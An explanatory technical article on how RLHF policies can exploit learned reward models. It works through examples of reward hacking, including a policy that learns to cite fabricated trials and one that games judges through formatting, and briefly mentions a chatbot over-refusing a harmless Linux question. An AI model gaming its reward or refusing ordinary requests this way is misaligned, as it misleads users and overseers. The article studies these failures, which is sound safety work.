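# Why a good reward model does not automatically yield safe iterative policy improvement in RLHF

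## Reward models, online training and what would count as safe improvement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as writing a poem, giving advice or refusing a request in the right tone. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is called the policy, meaning that it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

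ChatGPT made RLHF famous, and most later recipes descend from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Lambert's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes that recipe in three stages: fine-tune a model on roughly 10,000 example answers so that it follows instructions, train a reward model on comparisons (InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts), then optimise the policy against the reward model on another 31,000 prompts. Leading models now go through many more stages, and for mathematics and code an automatic check often replaces the reward model. Where no such check exists, developers still depend on a learned reward model. Even if it predicts held-out human choices well, training against it can fail to improve the policy or make it worse.

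### From comparisons to a score

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt and two answers, usually both sampled from models. An annotator picks the better answer, often using a scale to rate how much better it is. A five-point scale allows a tie, but Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Most pipelines then discard the rating and keep only which answer was preferred. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Another language model now often does the judging, as in the popular UltraFeedback dataset. Either way, the "chosen" answer is only the better of the pair, and both may be wrong.

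To turn choices into numbers, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

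The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, and the update is correspondingly larger.

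Since both answers in a pair share a prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. The loss also involves only the answers in the training pairs, so the scores for all other answers are extrapolations.

### What the policy maximises, and one step of training

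The usual objective is expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of training prompts. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when the policy gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

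*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) writes this objective first with $r^*$, the unknown human reward, and only then substitutes the learned $r_\theta$ as a surrogate. Developers want to maximise the first version and can only run the second. How much the substitution matters is visible in the exact solution, which has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

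With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring half a point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative odds by $e^5$, or about 150, whether or not the higher score is correct.

In practice nobody solves for the optimum directly. An optimiser moves towards it in many small steps, each of which goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. These need no human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and left the human choices out of the RL stage.
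2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the current policy. These are the rollouts.
3. Score each rollout with the reward model, and compare its probability under the policy and under the frozen reference to get the KL penalty.
4. Update the policy's weights so that answers which did better than some baseline become more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose four answers to one prompt score 2, 1, 1 and 0, and each answer's baseline is the mean score of the other three. The best answer is 1.33 above its baseline, the worst is 1.33 below, and the middle two match theirs. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the update makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. The update therefore depends on how each answer's score compares with the scores of the policy's other attempts at the same prompt.

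The common methods differ mainly in how they use the scores:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains an extra network to predict the reward still to come at each token, reinforces tokens that beat the prediction, and clips the update so that one batch cannot move the policy far.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses the baseline in the example above, the mean score of the other answers to the prompt.
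- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by its standard deviation.
- Online DPO (the online form of Direct Preference Optimization) samples answers from the current policy, uses the scores to label a winner and a loser, and widens the gap between their probabilities.
- Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It changes no weights.

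### Three meanings of "accurate"

The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks as the labels do. The calculation is just a count. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, draws 1,024 pairs from UltraFeedback's test set, counts those in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, and divides. Written out, though, the quantity contains a distribution:

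$$\mathrm{Acc}_{D,\mu}(r) = \Pr_{x \sim D,\; (y_c, y_r) \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends on the prompts $D$ and the source of answers $\mu$. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual ceiling for accuracy on held-out preference data at 60–75%. That figure applies to pairs resembling the training pairs, but people often quote such numbers as if they described the model in general.

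A reward model can be accurate on a benchmark, where $\mu$ is a fixed collection of answers, typically from a mixture of other models. It can be accurate on the current policy's answers, where both answers in a pair are rollouts and $\mu$ changes with every update. Or it can be accurate on every possible answer, including those no model has produced yet.

Benchmark answers are a poor substitute for a policy's own answers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that a policy assigned to its own answers and to the dataset's answers on 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The policy's own answers were more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Something like this is expected, since a model tends to sample answers to which it assigns high probability. But it means that a reward model's accuracy on the dataset is measured mostly on answers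 the policy would seldom write.

A reward model can fail on some prompts and not others. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained heavily for harmlessness on HH-RLHF that refuse questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gives these refusals high scores, while a reward model kept out of training penalises them. This conflict does not arise on the BeaverTails dataset, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is correct, so testing the reward model only on harmful prompts would not have revealed the problem.

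A reward model cannot be tested on every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives about $10^{1000}$ strings of 200 tokens. Accuracy on all of them is still a useful ideal, because if $r_\theta$ matched the true reward everywhere, up to a constant for each prompt, the surrogate objective and the real one would have the same solution. Perfect ranking would not be quite enough, because the sizes of the reward gaps also matter. A reward model could always score a dangerous answer below a dull one, but only by a tenth of a point when the true gap is enormous. Optimisation would then make dangerous answers more likely if this brought small gains elsewhere.

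### What safe improvement would mean

Developers rarely stop after one round of RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that reward-model training is a recurring step in iterative workflows. A round here means one cycle of collecting preferences, training or updating the reward model, and optimising the policy, so successive rounds produce policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2$ and so on.

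The series improves safely if no policy is worse than the one before it on the true reward, including on rare but serious cases. Let $V^*(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's answers over the prompts it will meet in use, and let $h_k(\pi)$ be how often it gives a seriously harmful answer of type $k$. For every round $t$ and every type $k$, the requirement is

$$V^*(\pi_{t+1}) \ge V^*(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad h_k(\pi_{t+1}) \le h_k(\pi_t)$$

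The second condition is needed because averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose a round improves the answers to 9,999 of 10,000 prompts by 0.1 each but worsens the answer to the remaining prompt, from a user asking about a drug overdose, by 100. The average still rises by about 0.09, but the round counts as a failure under the definition.

These conditions don't include the reward model's score or the KL divergence, because a higher score matters only to the extent that it tracks the true reward, and a policy can stay near its reference and still get worse. Keeping the old policy meets the conditions, so it is always a safe option, though a developer will want some rounds to produce a real gain.

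This standard is demanding, and nobody can check it directly because nobody observes $r^*$. Developers have to argue that it is met using samples, human judgements and other models' scores. The first condition allows ordinary trade-offs, such as slightly duller jokes in exchange for better code, but the second allows none.

### Why developers train online at all

In its original, offline form, DPO trains the policy directly on fixed preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Because it needs no separate reward model or rollouts, it takes less compute and is much easier to run.

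*Rufus-Air* says it takes the harder route because the reward then acts on the policy's own rollouts instead of a fixed dataset. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that fresh answers can expose ranking failures that fixed pairs leave hidden. It also notes that online training works only on what the policy generates, so it cannot by itself teach a good behaviour that the policy almost never produces.

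The clearest early evidence came from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared two versions of IPO, a relative of DPO, with the same loss function. The offline version trained on answers from a fixed dataset, and the online version trained on answers from the current policy. A "golden" preference model stood in for human judgement. On all four datasets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations), the online version generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. Both versions eventually got worse with more training.

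The gap between online and offline training is surprising because the online version's preference model learned from the same pairs that the offline version trained on directly, so online training had no extra human information. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations, including wider data coverage, better answers in the data and larger policies, but none convincingly accounted for the gap. Offline training did improve when its data came from a policy close to the starting one, which amounts to imitating the first phase of online training.

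*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller advantage on real benchmarks. With a 13-billion-parameter model and five preference datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives theoretical support for on-policy training, proving that offline learners restricted to samples from the starting policy can need far more data than on-policy DPO with large enough batches.

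Online training seems to have a moderate advantage over DPO-style methods. Lambert judges DPO-style methods to be only slightly behind and still widely used, because quick iteration on data often matters more than the algorithm. He also describes two recent open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took chosen answers from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a tiny one, on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which model wrote them. Online training also relies more heavily on the reward model, which must score answers that no annotator has seen.

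### Objective mismatch

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also be used to classify which of two answers is better. Tang and colleagues also found that their offline policies classified answer pairs more accurately than their online ones but wrote worse answers. Across experiments, classification accuracy had little correlation with the quality of the answers a policy wrote.

Lambert and Calandra had already called this kind of gap in RLHF "objective mismatch". They took the phrase from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its environment and then uses the predictions to choose actions. Researchers in that field had found that training for the most accurate predictions is not the same as training for success at the task. In RLHF, the reward model takes the place of the predictive model, and it is harder to check because no environment supplies a true reward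 to compare it with.

They argue that RLHF has three parts that are not numerically linked. Reward-model training maximises agreement with held-out preferences. Policy training maximises the reward model's score. Evaluation measures something else, such as benchmark results or win rates against other models. Each part can succeed by its own measure while the final model disappoints. DPO merges the first two, which removes one possible source of failure, but choosing preference data and evaluating the model remain as hard as before.

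*The Alignment Ceiling*, by Lambert and Calandra, is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and its best-known example is contestable. It cites the refusal of Llama 2's chat model to explain how to kill a Linux process as a symptom of mismatch. In his later textbook, Lambert attributes such refusals partly to system prompts and to the guidelines behind the training data, and calls it inaccurate to blame the training method. The paper's criticism of engineering habit is stronger. Teams commonly treat a rising reward as proof of a better model, and use extra compute to search for stable runs in which it keeps rising. Lambert and Calandra argue that this search makes mismatch more likely.

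## Why an accurate reward model can still make the policy worse

A policy's score can rise while the policy gets worse because the score is the sum of the true reward and the reward model's error. Training raises this sum, and the objective counts an increase in either part equally.

### The error identity

Let $e(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - r^*(x,y)$ be the amount by which the reward model overscores an answer. Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be a policy's average score and $V^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. Then $V_\theta(\pi) = V^*(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$. Writing this for an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$ on the same prompts, and subtracting, gives

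$$V^*(\pi') - V^*(\pi) = \big[V_\theta(\pi') - V_\theta(\pi)\big] - \big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big]$$

The change in average true reward equals the change in average score minus the change in average error. This holds exactly, regardless of how the developers trained the policy or the reward model. A round of training therefore improves the policy on average only if the average score rises by more than the average error.

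A reward model that overscores every answer by 5 points does no harm, because its error is the same before and after training. But a reward model with almost no average error on the old policy's answers can make the policy much worse if training moves it towards the few answers that the reward model misjudges. A test on held-out data measures the error before training, but the identity also includes the error after training, on answers that did not exist when the developers ran the test.

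### A prompt with three kinds of answer

Suppose a user asks whether a supplement works. The reference policy usually summarises the evidence well, often gives a vague reply, and very rarely cites impressive trials that never took place. The reward model gives very high scores to replies that cite these fake trials.

| Kind of answer | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Score | Error |
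|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Poor | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

This reward model is excellent by the usual test. Among pairs of answers of different kinds, it correctly ranks the about 96% that contain a good answer and a poor one. It fails only on the 4% that include an exploiting answer.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.25$ the multipliers are about 55 for good answers, 1 for poor ones and 2,981 for exploiting ones. The shares 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 become weights of 32.8, 0.39 and 29.8, so the policy now cites fake trials 47% of the time. The same calculation at three penalties gives:

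| Penalty $\beta$ | Exploiting answers | Average score | Average true reward | Average error | Pairwise accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 96% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 47% | 1.47 | 0.05 | 1.42 | 1.3% |

As the penalty $\beta$ weakens, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks at about 0.76, near $\beta = 0.71$, and then falls. When $\beta$ is below about 0.37, the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. At the weakest penalty, the score rises by 0.85 and the average error by 1.39, so the true reward falls by 0.54. The reward model stays the same, but its accuracy on the policy's answers falls from 96% to 1.3%.

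Even an exact measurement of pairwise accuracy would not have revealed the problem. If the exploiting answers scored 1.01 instead of 2, every pair would keep its order and the accuracy would still be 96%, but the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.25$ would have a true reward of 0.95 instead of 0.05.

### Why the size of a mistake matters

A short calculation shows what pairwise accuracy leaves out. Let $t = 1/\beta$, so that $t$ grows as the penalty weakens, and let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for a single prompt. The true reward then changes at the rate

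$$\frac{d}{dt}V^*(\pi_t) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r^*, r_\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_t}\big[(r^*(y)-r^*(y'))\,(r_\theta(y)-r_\theta(y'))\big]$$

Each pair of answers contributes the difference in true reward multiplied by the difference in reward model score. The product is positive if the reward model ranks the pair correctly and negative if it doesn't. Pairwise accuracy measures how often this product is positive, regardless of its size.

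In the example, pairing a good answer with a poor one contributes $1 \times 1$. Pairing a good answer with an exploiting one contributes $-(2 \times 1)$, and pairing a poor answer with an exploiting one contributes $-(1 \times 2)$. Each mistake therefore cancels two correct rankings, so the true reward stops rising once accuracy on the policy's own pairs drops to two thirds. This threshold would differ for other prompts, so no fixed level of accuracy is safe.

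The formula also shows that if the reward model ranked every pair correctly, no product would be negative, and the true reward on this prompt could not fall. The guarantee is weaker in a real network, where all prompts share the same weights and training can accept a loss on one prompt, which the reward model understates, in exchange for small gains on others.

### How far the error can grow

The identity needs the error on the new policy's answers, but developers know most about the error on the data that trained the reward model. A standard inequality connects them. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers in the reward model's training data, $D_\pi$ the distribution that the policy produces, and $w = D_\pi / D_{\text{train}}$ the ratio of their probabilities. Reweighting the training data by $w$ turns an average over it into an average over the policy's answers,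 and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[w\,|e|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}[e^2]}$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2(D_\pi \| D_{\text{train}})$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over the training distribution. Since $w$ averages to 1 there, the average of $w^2$ is $1 + \chi^2$, and so

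$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}|e| \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\pi \| D_{\text{train}})}\;\times\;\text{root-mean-square error on } D_{\text{train}}$$

The first factor measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data, and it multiplies the reward model's error on that data.

Suppose the reward model in the example learned from the reference policy's answers. Its root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 3^2} = 0.3$. At $\beta = 0.25$ the ratio $w$ is 0.87 for good answers, 0.02 for poor ones and 47 for exploiting ones, so the first factor in the bound is 4.78. The bound is then 1.43, and the actual error is 1.42. At $\beta = 1$ the bound is looser, at 0.33 for an actual error of 0.11.

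The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is tight when the reward model's error is largest exactly where the policy has raised probabilities most. Optimisation pushes the policy towards this case because it raises probabilities most where scores are highest, and large overestimates of reward produce high scores.

For long answers, the bound is usually too large to be a useful numerical guarantee. If an answer's tokens were independent and each contributed a factor of only 1.05 to $1 + \chi^2$, then $1 + \chi^2$ would be about 17,000 for a 200-token answer, and the bound would be about 130 times the training error.

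This factor can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If a policy raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to 0.001, the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) makes the general point that errors can grow exponentially between the reference and the new policy even when the KL divergence is bounded.

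Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove an extreme version of this failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. The two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed, so this extreme failure may be uncommon today. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true reward, and the three-answer example does not depend on heavy tails.

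### What the general theory establishes

Theorists often measure failure by regret, the gap between a policy's true reward and that of the best available policy. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri and colleagues argue that a reward model with a small training error can still produce a policy with high regret. For example, a reward model might have an error of 3 on answers that make up one in a million of its training distribution, and no error elsewhere. Its root-mean-square error is 0.003, and a test on 10,000 answers from that distribution has about a 1% chance of including any of the bad ones. But if a policy learns to write only those answers, the reward model's average error on the policy's output is 3.

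Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could avoid such traps. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that none can do so in general. They study algorithms that sample answers from a fixed base policy and see only the reward model's scores and the answers' probabilities. For any such algorithm, some combination of true reward and reward model leaves a regret of at least

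$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

$\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error on the base policy's answers. $C$, which must be at least 16, limits how far the better policy may lie from the base policy, again measured by $1 + \chi^2$. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 and $C = 100$, the loss is at least 0.125, so the product in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound is not just an artefact of a loose proof. This is a worst case, though, and a policy can have regret and still improve. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the policy is 0.26 short of perfect but 0.15 better than before.

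Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, build the same inequality into a bound for the whole procedure. They compare the objective a developer can compute, from $n$ prompts with $K$ rollouts each, with the objective under the true reward. The gap is at most the sum of three terms:

- Sampling error comes from using finitely many prompts and rollouts, and shrinks as their number grows.
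- Reward shift error is the Cauchy-Schwarz product above.
- KL clipping error arises because developers often cap extreme log-probability ratios when they estimate the KL penalty.

Evaluating on more prompts or drawing more rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the policy's average score under the reward model, but it doesn't reduce the difference between that average score and the policy's average true reward.

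The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reward model's squared error on its training data is bounded, and the log-probability ratios have a finite average. The most important assumption is that the training distribution gives some probability to everything the policy may write, and that the chi-squared divergence between the two is finite. Language models meet the first condition almost automatically because they give every string some probability, but the divergence can still be very large. The squared error is measured against the true reward, which pairwise labels do not provide. The theorem therefore shows what to reduce but gives no number that a developer could compute from ordinary preference data.

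Tang, Chen and He also split the shift into a prompt factor and a policy factor. Suppose coding questions make up 5% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts used for rollouts. The prompt factor is then $\sqrt{0.5^2/0.05 + 0.5^2/0.95}$, or about 2.3, before the policy has changed.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap to the best policy shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts. They assume that the true rewards are available during training and are linear in known features, so their result covers learning from a limited set of prompts but does not account for errors in the reward model.

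There is also a more hopeful kind of result. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation $\rho$ between score and true reward on the old policy's answers. If $\rho$ is positive, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta V^*}{\sigma^*} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta V_\theta}{\sigma_\theta} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ marks the change from the old policy to the new one, $\sigma^*$ and $\sigma_\theta$ are the standard deviations of true reward and score on the old policy's answers, and $\chi^2$ now measures distance from the old policy. In the three-answer example the correlation is 0.83. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.12 at penalties of 1 and 0.5, where the actual gains are 0.15 and 0.13. It guarantees nothing at 0.25, where the policy does get worse.

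*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) sharpens this by finding the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the example, the resulting bound gives the exact change at all three penalties, because with only three kinds of answer the true reward is already that worst case.

Both guarantees depend on the correlation with the true reward, which developers can only estimate. Even if the correlation is good at the start, a policy trained without a penalty can still get worse. In an experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a small reward model's scores correlated with those of a larger one that stood in for the true reward. Training on the small model with no penalty cut the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

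### Why more of the same data may not help

These bounds take the reward model's errors as given. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why even unlimited comparison data can fail to eliminate those errors.

Suppose all the comparisons involve answers from the starting policy $\pi_0$. With enough of them, the reward model approaches the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise the average loss on $\pi_0$'s answers. Once training has produced a different policy $\pi$, the developers would rather have the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the loss on $\pi$'s answers. By definition,

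$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are typically equal only before the first update. Statisticians call an estimate inconsistent if it approaches the wrong value however much data it receives. Here the reward model is inconsistent for every policy except the first, so the policy updates computed from it are generally inconsistent too.

Suppose a crude reward model can detect only whether an answer sounds confident. Among the starting policy's answers, confident ones win 80% of comparisons against unconfident ones, so the best score gap under the Bradley-Terry model is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. During training, the policy learns to sound confident even when it is wrong, and confident answers then win only 30% of comparisons. The best gap is now $\ln(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85. More comparisons of the starting policy's answers would still give a gap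 of 1.39.

The argument assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly. The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, because if the reward model could represent the human reward exactly and the data covered every answer, the same parameters would be best for both policies. The assumption is reasonable, since no real reward model is that good. But the argument does not establish how large the gap is, and it might be small for a big, flexible reward model.

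Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each answer is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model was accurate around the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then declined. A network that small is bound to misfit, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect is in language models. To refresh the reward model, they reweight the old comparisons to resemble the current policy's answers, which is one of several ways to do so.

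### Harmless errors and weak signals

The three-answer example assumes that training reaches the optimal policy for each penalty. Real training takes a limited number of small steps, which can make some errors harmless.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability along the way. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's logit (its unnormalised log-probability) grows at the rate

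$$\pi(y)\,\big(r_\theta(y) - V_\theta(\pi)\big)$$

If we treat each kind of answer in the example as a single answer, the exploiting answer initially grows at a rate of $0.01 \times 1.38$, or 0.014, and the good answer at $0.60 \times 0.38$, or 0.228. The good answer grows about 16 times as fast despite its lower score because the policy writes it 60 times as often.

If the reward model errs only on sufficiently improbable answers, training on its scores provably stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. The proof covers a single prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. Its condition is also demanding, because the probability it allows for the misjudged answers shrinks exponentially with training time. With the example's rewards halved to fit its range, the theorem guarantees that the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most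 0.1 only until the good answer's logit has risen by about 0.03, which is hardly any training. Errors may stay harmless for much longer than the theorem guarantees, but a developer who runs many rounds should not count on it.

The same formula explains how a perfect reward model can fail to help. If every rollout for a prompt earns the same reward, each one matches its baseline and the update is zero. Suppose one answer in a thousand is excellent and the rest are equally bad. Then 99.6% of groups of four rollouts contain no excellent answer and produce no update.

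Mediocre answers can also slow training. Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of writing a mediocre answer worth 0.5, a 0.1% chance of writing an excellent one worth 1, and otherwise writes answers worth 0. The mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 120 times as fast as the excellent one's. Shang and colleagues prove that such an answer can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, even on the exact true reward. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a low score can then speed up improvement, so a less accurate reward model is sometimes better for training.

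The table sets these problems against the three meanings of "accurate", taking each to mean perfect ranking of the answers in question.

| What can block safe improvement | Accurate on a benchmark | Accurate on the current policy's answers | Accurate on every possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model misranks answers the policy writes now | Remains | Solved for the prompts tested | Solved |
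| It misranks answers the policy will write after more training | Remains | Remains | Solved |
| It ranks answers correctly but misjudges the gaps between them | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless the gaps are right too |
| The scores are correct but give too weak a signal | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The average improves while a rare, serious harm becomes more common | Remains | Remains | Remains |

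## What benchmark accuracy tells you before training

Developers usually choose a reward model before training a policy, based mainly on its score on published benchmarks. Measuring that score takes little compute, but finding out what kind of policy the reward model produces takes a full training run. Several groups have trained policies with many different reward models to see whether benchmark scores predicted the results.

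### How a benchmark is built and scored

A benchmark is a set of prompts, each with a better answer and at least one worse one. *RM-Bench*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), is a careful example. For factual questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a jailbreak prompt made it insert an error, and human annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, *RM-Bench* sampled many GPT-4o answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the better answer is a refusal if the prompt is harmful, and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

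A reward model's benchmark score is normally its pairwise accuracy, which depends heavily on how the answer pairs were made. RM-Bench includes every answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. The top reward model on its leaderboard, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 89.0% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate in style. Its accuracy was 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate.

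Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between scores. In one of the benchmark's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Its accuracy is 50%, because it scored the correct answer 0.01 above the short wrong answer but 0.18 below the long one. Training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to write the longer wrong answer.

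Some benchmarks set one good answer against three bad ones and count a success only if the good answer beats all three. Random guessing scores 25% on this format, compared with 50% on pairs. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would score about 73% if its mistakes were independent, so scores on different benchmarks are often not comparable.

### Equal scores, opposite results

Some newer reward models are generative: they write out a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge, while RRM-32B is larger and was trained specifically for judging. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks.

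| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Each reward model then supervised a Qwen3-8B policy trained with PPO under identical settings. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the policy earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. An answer much longer than the fixed one counted as a loss, so the policy could not win just by padding.

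The reward rose steadily in both runs, but periodic tests on maths, science, code, instruction-following and conversation showed that the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Developers who checked only benchmark accuracy before training and the reward during it would have had no warning of the collapse. The successful policy's average score rose from 53.9 to 59.1 because of large gains on three conversation tests, but its scores on the other five tests fell slightly.

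Lai and colleagues' explanation is that RRM-32B often preferred the right answer for the wrong reason, which they call spurious correctness. In their illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A reward model that prefers the first answer for its bullet points ranks the pair correctly. But a policy trained with it can earn reward by adding bullet points, without making its answers more sympathetic.

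To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and then check whether the reward model's explanation picked out the same deciding factors. Their proposed fidelity score is the share of all pairs for which the reward model gives both the correct verdict and a matching reason. On HelpSteer3, it is 44.5% for Qwen3-14B and 30.6% for RRM-32B. Across the seven reward models they used to train policies, the fidelity score's correlation with the policies' average results was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

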